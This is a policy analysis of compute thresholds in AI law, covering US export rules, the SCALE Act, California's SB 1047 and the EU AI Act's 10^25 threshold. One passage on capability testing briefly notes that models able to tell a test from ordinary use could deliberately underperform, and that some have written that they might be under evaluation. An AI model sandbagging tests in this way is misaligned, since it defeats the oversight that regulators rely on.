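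Most of the rule was about chips, but a new control-list entry, 4E091, covered the parameters of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such parameters abroad. The bureau would normally have refused one unless the recipient was in a close US partner country, such as Britain or Japan. Open-weight models were exempt.

The entry also excluded some closed models above 10^26. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if they could download a better one for free. It therefore pegged the threshold to the best open-weight model:

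threshold = 10^26 or N, whichever is larger

N is the number of operations it would take, using the most efficient published training methods, to match the most advanced open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. It isn't the compute the model's developer actually used. If the developer had wasted half its computation, N would be about half of what it used.

### Classifying a model

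A company would first have added up the operations used to train its model, including fine-tuning. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single AI model, the company would also have had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's parameters were also unpublished, the company would have had to add the operations used to train it too.

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of the training uses text generated by another of its unpublished models. That second model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^24 to generate the text. The total is 1.21 × 10^26, so the first model exceeds 10^26 even though its own training did not.

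The company would then have compared this total with N. It would have needed a licence if matching the best open-weight model took 8 × 10^25 operations, but not if it took 1.5 × 10^26. To find N, the company could have relied on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If none of them had published a figure, the company could have asked the bureau to classify the model.

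A modified open-weight model had a separate test. It stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher. (The explanation at the front of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which would have left a developer between the two numbers unsure of the law.)

Since N is a number of operations, the exclusion didn't quite match its purpose. A company with efficient secret methods could use fewer than N operations to train a model more capable than any open-weight model, and export it freely, while one with poor methods could need a licence for a model worse than the open-weight one. The bureau knew about such differences, because it wrote in the same document that proprietary algorithms let closed developers get more capability from the same compute.

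### Why the threshold could only rise

A summary in the National Law Review describes the exclusion as letting the scale "float upwards". The scale could move only upwards, because 10^26 was a minimum and the entry said that N should not fall with algorithmic improvements. The stated reason was to give exporters certainty.

Without that provision, an exporter could lose its exemption through no action of its own. Suppose N is 3 × 10^26 operations and a company exports, without a licence, a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. If published methods improve threefold a year, N would fall below 2 × 10^26 in under five months. The company would then need a licence to send the same parameters to another customer, even though copies were already abroad.

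This certainty makes the threshold less accurate over time. If no better open-weight model appears for two years, N stays at 3 × 10^26. If methods keep improving threefold a year during that time, a closed model trained with slightly fewer than N operations would then perform about as well as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 operations using the earlier methods. It would still need no licence, despite being far more capable than the open-weight model that justified the exclusion.

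A pegged threshold also lets outsiders change how strict the rule is. A Chinese laboratory could have weakened the American control by publishing a better model. This makes sense for an export control, because the model would then be available to everyone the control was meant to stop. But a safety law pegged the same way would stop covering dangerous closed models as soon as someone published an equally dangerous open one.

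When the bureau issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold would probably have started at 10^26. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but the new administration abandoned the rule before then by declining to enforce it, and AGORA lists it as defunct. No company had to classify a model under the entry, and the agencies never had to show that they could calculate N.

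### A limit tied to China's own chips

In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), suggested a "rolling technical threshold" for AI chips sold to China. Under this threshold, American companies could sell China only chips marginally better than the best it made at a commercially relevant scale. China's total AI computing power would also have to stay below 10% of America's.

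Moolenaar objected to limits based on American technology, such as letting China buy the fourth-best American chip or one with half the performance of the best. If the best American chip scores 1,000 on some measure and the best Chinese one scores 100, the half-performance rule allows sales of chips scoring up to 500. If the American score then doubles to 2,000, the limit rises to 1,000 even if Chinese manufacturers have made no progress. A limit tied to China's production would stay near 100.

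In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, H.R. 8306, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The House referred it to the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees. There is no record of the mechanism being used. Even if the bill had become law on the day Moolenaar introduced it, the first limit wouldn't have been due until April 2027.

The bill covers China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, but only chips designed by their companies and manufactured in China count towards the limit. It would work as follows:

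1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of chip performance, including processing power, connection speed and memory.
2. They estimate how many AI chips the rival countries make, own and can reach over the internet, and how good those chips are.
3. Within a year, and at least annually afterwards, the Secretary sets a limit of no more than 110% of the performance of the best qualifying chip. The Secretary denies applications to export anything better.
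4. A chip qualifies only if its makers produce it steadily, in quantities that could meet at least 25% of the rival countries' yearly demand. Prototypes don't count.
5. If no chip qualifies, the Secretary denies all applications.
6. The limit can't fall from one period to the next unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a reduction is necessary to address a specific national security threat.

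The bill doesn't require the Secretary to approve any sale, even one within the limit. Companies would also have to meet other conditions, such as certifying that exports won't delay orders from American customers.

### Three years under the bill

The example uses a single performance score and two invented Chinese chips. Chip A scores 100 and chip B scores 130.

| Year | Yearly demand | Needed to qualify | Output of A | Output of B | Limit |
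|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 million | 500,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 | 110 |
| 2 | 2.4 million | 600,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 | 143 |
| 3 | 4.0 million | 1,000,000 | None | 900,000 | No chip qualifies |

In the first year, chip A sets the limit. An American company can apply to sell a chip that scores 105 but not one that scores 120, even though some Chinese customers already have the better chip B. In the second year, chip B qualifies and the limit rises to 143. Because of the volume requirement, China can't raise the limit just by announcing a prototype, whereas a single large training run can raise a frontier-relative threshold tenfold.

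In the third year, two of the draft's rules conflict. The makers of chip B have increased production, but demand has grown faster, so no chip qualifies and the Secretary must deny every application. Yet the bill also says that the limit can't fall below 143 without a written finding. The denial rule probably takes precedence, since nothing in the bill requires the Secretary to approve a sale. But a company that had designed a chip scoring 140 for this market would have lost that market because Chinese demand grew, although no one's technology had changed.

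The starting point could have resembled the third year. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Even if all of these had been the same model, that model would have qualified only if total demand from the rival countries was 800,000 chips or fewer that year. Above that level, the bill would have blocked all sales.

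### The cap on total computing power

The bill also limits the rival countries' total AI hardware, including chips they make themselves and chips they rent abroad. The Secretary would presume that an application should be denied if the sale would raise that total above 5% of the amount in the United States, half the share Moolenaar first proposed. This deals with the clustering problem that defeated MTOPS, which Moolenaar describes in his letter as "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

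The cap could become the stricter of the two limits. In the example, Chinese companies make 1.7 million chips in the first two years. If the United States has fewer than 34 million comparable chips by then, the Chinese chips alone would exceed the 5% cap, and the Secretary would presume against every export, however weak the chip. Moolenaar's letter puts American deployments at around 14 million AI chips in 2025, so either outcome is possible.

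### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the SCALE Act say it would keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips without helping China make breakthroughs it couldn't achieve alone. They also call the system predictable, because it relies on published measurements (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026).

The two aims conflict. The bill's statement of policy includes crowding China's own chips out of its market by selling American ones, but a 5% cap that also counts Chinese production leaves little room for enough sales to do that. The cap is therefore too strict for anyone who wants to sell widely in China. Those who want to slow Chinese AI as much as possible may still object to selling chips even 10% better than China can make. Moolenaar himself warns in his letter that "even moderately better chips" would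 hurt American AI companies.

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, American computer makers argued that the MTOPS controls would shift sales to foreign competitors, who would spend the profits on research and catch up. The same objection applies to AI thresholds. Supporters of the MTOPS controls replied that the United States shouldn't arm nations that threatened it. The commercial stakes were small then, since China bought only about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004.

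The bill is also less predictable than its supporters suggest. A company can't work out the limit itself, because the limit depends on intelligence estimates of Chinese production and demand, and the Secretary may keep some of the information secret. China could also mislead the people making those estimates, either by exaggerating its output to get better American chips or by concealing some of it to protect Huawei from competition.

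An overestimate would be hard to undo. Suppose analysts estimate 700,000 units for chip B in the second year and later learn that the true figure was 400,000. Neither chip had qualified, so the Secretary should have denied every application instead of raising the limit to 143. If chip A later qualified again, the limit should be 110. But the Secretary could set it below 143 only to address a specific national security threat, and a mistake in an earlier estimate may not count as one. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same weakness, since an overestimate of N would have been hard to reverse without taking away the certainty promised to exporters.

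Two years after the first assessment, the bill would let the Secretary add, change or remove measures on 90 days' notice to Congress, although either of two committees could block a change or removal. Until then, chip designers would know which measures counted and could improve chips in ways those measures missed. Computer buyers did something similar when they linked machines that MTOPS rated separately.

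## Can capability tests make up for an outdated compute threshold?

Capability tests can make up for an outdated compute threshold, but only if the law can also require them for models below the threshold. The most common proposal uses compute to decide which models developers must test, so a dangerous model that took little compute to train would not have to be tested.

### Three ways to combine them

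A sequential law uses compute to select models, then uses test results to decide their duties. An alternative law covers any model that reaches either the compute threshold or a capability threshold. A joint law covers only models that reach both.

Existing models show how much the choice matters. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines the results of four public tests into one capability score. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, uses GPT-4o's score as an example threshold. The table pairs that score with the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

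| Model | Training compute | Score | Sequential | Alternative | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Testing only | Covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest with less than a tenth of the compute, and only the alternative law covers it. The sequential law, which Heim and Koessler favour, as does Transformer, corrects over-inclusion by sparing Llama the heavier duties, but it still leaves out DeepSeek-V3, so under-inclusion remains. A legislature could cover DeepSeek-V3 by starting tests at 10^24 operations, but algorithmic progress would eventually make that number out of date too.

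A joint law misses every model that a compute threshold misses, and some others. The drawback of an alternative law is that developers far below the compute threshold have to work out whether their models reach the capability threshold.

### The equivalence clause in SB 1047

The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, which reproduces the clause, describes it as an attempt to future-proof the bill.

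The clause's effective compute threshold falls automatically as methods improve, because the reference level of performance stays fixed at 2024. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a developer in 2027 can match the reference with 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and the clause covers the resulting model. If it falls tenfold a year, 10^23 operations are enough. No agency has to measure the rate, and if progress stalls, the effective threshold stops falling.

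All of this depends on the clause including a year. An earlier version, as paraphrased in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, did not include one. A developer could have read that version as referring to a model trained with 10^26 operations using current methods. The reference model would then have improved as fast as other models, and the effective threshold would have stayed near 10^26 operations.

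Because the year was fixed, the reference model may never have existed. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. A developer would have had to estimate how well such a model would have scored, then forecast the score of its own model before training it.

The clause also didn't specify which tests counted, except that they should be commonly used for leading models. A model might score higher than the reference model in mathematics but lower in coding. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared the bill would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability that did worse on every benchmark.

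It was also unclear whose methods mattered. Suppose that in 2026 a developer using published methods needs 10^25 operations to match the reference, and a start-up with secret methods needs only 4 × 10^24. The start-up plans a run of 5 × 10^24. It is exempt if the clause refers to what that much compute normally produces, but has to comply if the clause refers to what this start-up will produce. In the second case, outsiders can't tell that the start-up has to comply, because its methods are secret.

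Most developers would still have known whether the clause covered them, since a hobbyist's model is far below the reference and a leading laboratory's is far above it. The state could have reduced the uncertainty for those in between by naming a reference model and a set of tests each year. Instead, the legislature deleted the clause. The June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. The May draft had offered an alternative to the compute threshold, so it could cover efficient models below 10^26 operations. The cost condition that the June text added could only exempt cheaper models above that number. The final version, which the Governor vetoed, kept the cost condition but let a state agency reset the compute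 number from 2027.

### The AI Act's two side doors

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have them. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below that threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it should be exempt.

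The Commission brings a model in by designating it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. For models that power AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, argues that even a less advanced model can harm society if it is very widely used. The provider must wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then give new reasons.

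This power suits a model like DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025, which was close to the frontier but had used little compute. It is less suited to a dangerous model behind the frontier, because the test in Annex XIII is whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, a model that can help with biological weapons may no longer qualify on capability, even though it can still give the same help.

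The Commission also can't designate a model that isn't general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for covering ESM3, a model of proteins that took about 10^24 operations to train. The paper finds the Act's definition ambiguous for biological models, although a recital mentions lower barriers to weapons development. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make ESM3's inclusion harder to argue for. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose model should normally be able to generate language, images or video, and models of weather or physical systems are given as an example of what falls outside the rules. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that turn out to be unusually versatile.

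A provider that wants a model exempted from the systemic-risk classification has to persuade the Commission that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The voice assistant in the first section's invented case would be a good candidate because it knew almost no chemistry. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act more generously to providers. It treats high-impact capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, so even a provider with a frontier model could contest the classification.

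Under the Act, providers submit these arguments when they notify the Commission of the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this can happen before training ends. In that case, the provider has to argue from a forecast of its model's capabilities.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a designation of any model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. The rules became enforceable only in August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should appear there unless confidentiality prevents it.

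### Classifying models by test score

The study by Hobbhahn and colleagues offers a method the Commission could use to classify models by capability, though the study is outside advice and not the Commission's position. They ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 and HumanEval (programming). They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best captured the differences between models.

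A model's score is a weighted sum of its results on four tests, minus 5.25. Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

The regulator picks a reference model it considers borderline, and any model whose combined test score is at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The ranking of models hardly changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues left out any one of the tests. Close to the threshold, though, a small difference on one test can change how a model is classified. A version of Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap.

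To keep costs down, a developer would stop testing as soon as a model scored poorly, for example below 65% on MMLU-Pro. As a rule of thumb, no test should cost more than $1,000 or take a skilled employee more than three days. This partly answers Transformer's objection that testing every model would ruin start-ups. But tests for specific dangers cost much more, and a general score is a poor substitute for them. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that a model with an unremarkable general score may still help with cyberattacks. Vanschoren would screen all general-purpose models cheaply, then run the expensive tests on those that score well, show warning signs or will be used in high-risk fields.

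Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the tests and the threshold every six months. Their example of a reference model in February 2025 was GPT-4o, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more realistic. An early version of o1 scored 2.79, and a threshold at that level would have excluded both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This follows from the Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models. A capability threshold can therefore rise with the frontier, as a compute threshold can. To keep covering a fixed level of capability, a legislature has to keep its reference model fixed, as the SB 1047 clause did.

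### How far to trust the tests

The duty to protect a model during training applies before test results are available, so it has to depend on compute or a forecast. The June text of SB 1047 used both. A developer could claim an exemption before training if it expected the model to be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that claimed the exemption in good faith but was wrong had 30 days after training to report the mistake, and had to stop operating the model until it complied with the full rules. If a developer is below the compute threshold and doesn't expect its model to be dangerous, neither compute nor a forecast would require it to protect the model during training.

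Tests also have to be replaced as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a test once the three best models scored within one percentage point of the maximum, and they suspected that by May 2025 HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. Replacing a test is straightforward if the threshold follows the frontier, but under a fixed threshold the regulator has to run the old reference model on each new test, so it would need to keep a working copy of that model.

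Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested badly. In the Joint Research Centre study, DeepSeek-V3 came fifth of 33 models, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, came 31st because it kept reaching its text limit before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the problem because the result was absurd. A smaller error of the same kind could go unnoticed and leave a dangerous model outside the rules.

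California's legislators faced this problem when they drafted the exemption. In May, their draft required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. In June, they changed this to "reasonable assurance" and added that it did not mean full certainty. Developers still had to leave a safety margin and account for the possibility that outside experts could fine-tune the model to bring out the capability.

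A developer might also want its model to score low. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that customers would then think the model was weak. This is persuasive for mathematics and programming, but companies don't lose sales because their models are bad at designing pathogens. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid training on the test questions, use hidden questions to catch cheating, and accept the regulator's result over the developer's if the regulator got better performance with the same methods.

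A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could do worse on purpose, and testers may not notice if it doesn't write down its reasons. Some models have written in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, though this doesn't show that they hid any ability. Fine-tuning a model to perform the task, which the SB 1047 text allowed for, is a better check than asking it to, but it costs more and may still fail.

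Test results are therefore a better reason to bring a model under the rules than to release it from them. One convincing demonstration can show that a model has a dangerous capability, although under the AI Act the Commission would still have to find the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A rebuttal, or an exemption under a sequential or joint law, depends on the model lacking a capability, so a regulator should make either one provisional and test again when the developer improves the model.

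### Revenue, research spending and training cost

Other proposals pair a compute threshold with a spending threshold. The $100 million condition in SB 1047 would have raised the effective compute threshold as chips became cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, buys about twice as many now and would buy 1.1 × 10^27 in 2030. On Scharre's higher cost estimate, the condition would have had no effect in 2024 and would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^26 in 2030. The bill also adjusted the dollar amount for inflation, which would have raised the effective threshold a little further. A spending condition like this spares small developers without anyone having to update the number, but it exempts increasingly capable models.

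A revenue condition like the one in SB 53 is easy to check, but it can miss a laboratory that spends billions on research before it sells anything. A condition based on research and development spending would catch that laboratory. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest such spending as a possible trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of regulating model by model.

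A threshold based on a company's AI research spending is attractive because the company's security practices and internal use of unreleased models affect the risk from everything it builds. A company covered by such a threshold also couldn't escape its duties by distilling a model or by moving computation from training to use. However, a fixed spending threshold goes out of date as budgets grow, much as a fixed compute threshold does. Companies would also have some freedom in deciding which expenses to call AI research.

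In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the group advising California on frontier models, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) prefer compute thresholds to developer-level thresholds for now. They argue that the special difficulties come from the models, not the companies that make them. They would pair compute with capability tests and protect small businesses through explicit exemptions or lighter duties. A developer might also get an exemption for a model that had been in use for months without adding to a particular risk.

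No condition based on a company's size or spending would cover the start-up in the first section's invented case, which spent about $5 million training a model that could help with chemical weapons. The law would cover it only if a capability test applied at 3 × 10^25 operations and someone had a reason to run the test.

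## How can the European Commission change the AI Act's threshold?

The European Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. The Commission has never changed the threshold, which is still the 10^25 operations that negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

### The power and the procedure

Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, jointly adopt EU laws such as the AI Act. They often authorise the Commission to change technical details later through delegated acts, so that they don't have to pass a new law each time. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but can't amend it.

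Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when they need to change "to reflect the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty. It would be hard to enforce, because the article sets no deadline and lets the Commission judge when a change is necessary. Sweden won a court case in 2015 after the Commission failed to adopt a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the law in that case had set a deadline. A government that sued over the AI threshold would have to show that 10^25 was so outdated that the Commission had no choice.

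Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts chosen by each member state. It normally also invites public comments for four weeks. The AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, can discuss the draft too, according to the European Commission.
2. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council.
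3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council, where population counts as well as the number of states.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Suppose the Commission finishes a draft on 4 January 2027 and public comments close on 1 February. If officials take a month to revise and translate the text, the Commission can adopt it on 1 March, and the objection period ends on 1 June. The new threshold could apply later in June, about five months after the draft was finished, or in September if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. It could apply in spring if both agreed early, but they are unlikely to hurry over a disputed change.

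In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. If every review led to a new threshold, the Commission would have to start on the next change almost as soon as the last one took effect.

A delegated act may save little time when Parliament and the Council want to act quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. Parliament and the Council adopted it less than eight months later as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

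The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

### Should the number go up or down?

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that the threshold should rise. Article 3(64) ties them to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that changes as those models advance. The European Commission similarly says in its published answers about general-purpose models that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

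When the Act entered into force in August 2024, its threshold of 10^25 operations was a fifth of the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5.0 × 10^25. The same fraction of the largest known run today, Grok 4's, would be 10^26.

If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would now have to be about 7.6 × 10^23 operations to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^25 in August 2024. That is about 130 times lower than 10^26.

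The examples in Article 51(3) don't show which of these the legislature meant. One example, algorithmic improvements, is a weaker reason to lower the threshold under the Act's definition than it would be if the threshold tracked a fixed level of capability, because the leading companies also use better algorithms to train stronger models. Lowering the threshold would still make sense if many developers could match the leaders with far less compute, as DeepSeek-V3 nearly did.

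The other example is increased hardware efficiency, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. But if the drafters misunderstood what better chips do, as Heim and Koessler suspect, this example gives the Commission little guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think it would then need to rise regularly in line with training compute, which had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

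If the threshold had risen at that rate since August 2024, it would now be between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26. The higher figure is almost 90% of the compute used in the largest known training run, because the largest runs have recently grown more slowly than the trend. A threshold tied to the old trend could soon cover no models, so the Commission would do better to look at actual training runs.

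Erben and colleagues also write that the threshold would have to fall if efficiency improved faster than training compute grew. The lower threshold would also cover many old models, so the rules might have to exempt models developed before a certain date.

### Would a tenfold rise be lawful?

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to give the Commission power to change only "non-essential elements" of a law. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that political choices, such as how to weigh conflicting interests, belong to the legislature. The Commission can therefore use a delegated act to adjust how the AI Act identifies models with systemic risk, but not to change the Act's basic aims.

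A tenfold rise in the threshold would probably be lawful. Article 51(3) explicitly lets the Commission amend the threshold and doesn't limit the size of the change. The threshold also creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Raising it wouldn't change the definition of those capabilities or the duties that follow from systemic risk, and the Commission could still designate models below the new threshold.

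Article 51(3) doesn't require the Commission to preserve the overall level of protection when it changes the threshold, although the legislature has put that condition on another delegated power. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets the Commission relax some requirements for high-risk AI systems that other product laws already cover, but only if the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

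A challenger could reply that raising the threshold to 10^26 operations is a political choice, because it changes who is regulated. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 23 of the 25 models with a compute estimate were between 10^25 and 10^26. With the higher threshold, the Commission would have had to designate any of those 23 that it still wanted to cover. The argument would be much stronger against a rise to 10^28, because no known model has reached that level and the presumption would have no effect.

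The Commission's reasons for changing the threshold would also matter in court. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). At 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover Mistral Large 2, the largest European model on Epoch AI's list. But Article 51(3) allows changes that reflect the state of the art, and helping European companies is a different purpose. The Commission could defend a change more easily if it relied on evidence of how far the leading models have advanced.

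The EU's courts have annulled a delegated act for departing from its parent law. In 2018 the manufacturer Dyson won a case about energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The Commission had based the labels on tests with an empty dust container, although the law required information about energy consumption during use.

EU measures must also be proportionate, so they can't go further than their aim requires. This would matter most if the Commission lowered the threshold. If the threshold fell to 10^24 FLOP, a newly covered company could argue that the Commission should have designated the few dangerous models instead of presuming that all models of that size posed systemic risk. Judges usually accept the Commission's technical assessments unless the assessments are clearly wrong, so the company would probably need strong evidence that the new threshold covered mostly harmless models.

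### Could a formula replace the number?

Erben and colleagues suggest a frontier-relative threshold as one option. Supporters could argue that a formula is still a threshold and would reflect the state of the art better than a number the Commission rarely updates. Parliament and the Council could examine the formula before it took effect.

The legal objection to putting a formula in a delegated act is that Parliament and the Council could examine it only once. If the formula later raised the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, there would be no new delegated act for them to block. Revoking the Commission's power wouldn't help, because the act containing the formula would stay in force. The formula would keep changing the threshold, and the Commission could no longer correct it, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law.

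A formula based on a private group's estimates would be even harder to defend, because that group could change the law's scope by revising a figure. The Commission could reduce this risk by calculating the figure itself from providers' notifications, but it would still be changing the threshold without giving Parliament and the Council a chance to object.

A schedule of fixed numbers would be safer. The Commission could adopt a delegated act that sets the threshold at 10^26 for 2027 and 2 × 10^26 for 2028. Parliament and the Council would see both numbers before deciding whether to object, although the 2028 number might turn out to be wrong. No court has ruled on any of these options for the AI Act.

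### What has happened since the Act was adopted

Requests to raise the threshold began before the rules applied. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government had asked the Commission, in a document dated 20 January 2025, to update the threshold by 2 August. France also wanted a pause in new legislation. The two requests were compatible because the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law.

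*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26 by the same date. It argued that 10^25 covers less capable models than lawmakers intended, and it favoured assessing capabilities directly in the longer run. Bertuzzi reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. The number doesn't seem to have been a prominent issue for campaigners.

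The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, kept the threshold at 10^25, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Guidelines explain how the Commission applies the Act and can't change the threshold. But they can affect which models cross it, because they include an annex on training compute (European Commission (2025)).

For example, suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. The model is above the threshold only if the compute used to generate the data counts. The lobby-register submission asked the Commission to exclude that compute, partly because developers can't tell how much of it went into the data they end up using. The Commission has limited room to agree, because a recital of the Act includes synthetic data generation. But when the Commission decides smaller questions of this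 kind in guidelines, Parliament and the Council have no formal right to object.

In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update at the AI Board's next meeting, according to Bertuzzi. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Board has met six times since July 2025, most recently on 18 November 2026, and the Commission has not announced a new threshold.

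The 2026 amendments could also have changed the threshold, but they left Article 51 and the definition in Article 3(64) untouched. They restated Article 97 and kept the Commission's power to change the threshold. According to Bertuzzi's 2025 article, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

The Commission consulted the public in 2026 on procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines, as described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. It doesn't appear to have consulted on the threshold. A copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25 in September 2026, and the figure doesn't seem to have changed by early December.

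Since August, the Commission has therefore been enforcing a threshold that dates from 2023. It is uncertain how much work this creates. In the study by Erben and colleagues, forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The Commission can probably cope without raising the threshold if the true number is near the low end, but if it is in the hundreds, the Commission will have to raise the threshold or examine most of the models only briefly.

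## Who can change the thresholds in American AI laws?

Under the three state acts, agencies review the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Two earlier texts, one federal and one Californian, each gave an agency the power to change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let a federal official raise the threshold but not lower it.

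| Text | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timetable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | Either | "Regular", no dates | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (final version) | California's Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Either | Yearly from 2027 | Vetoed in 2024 |
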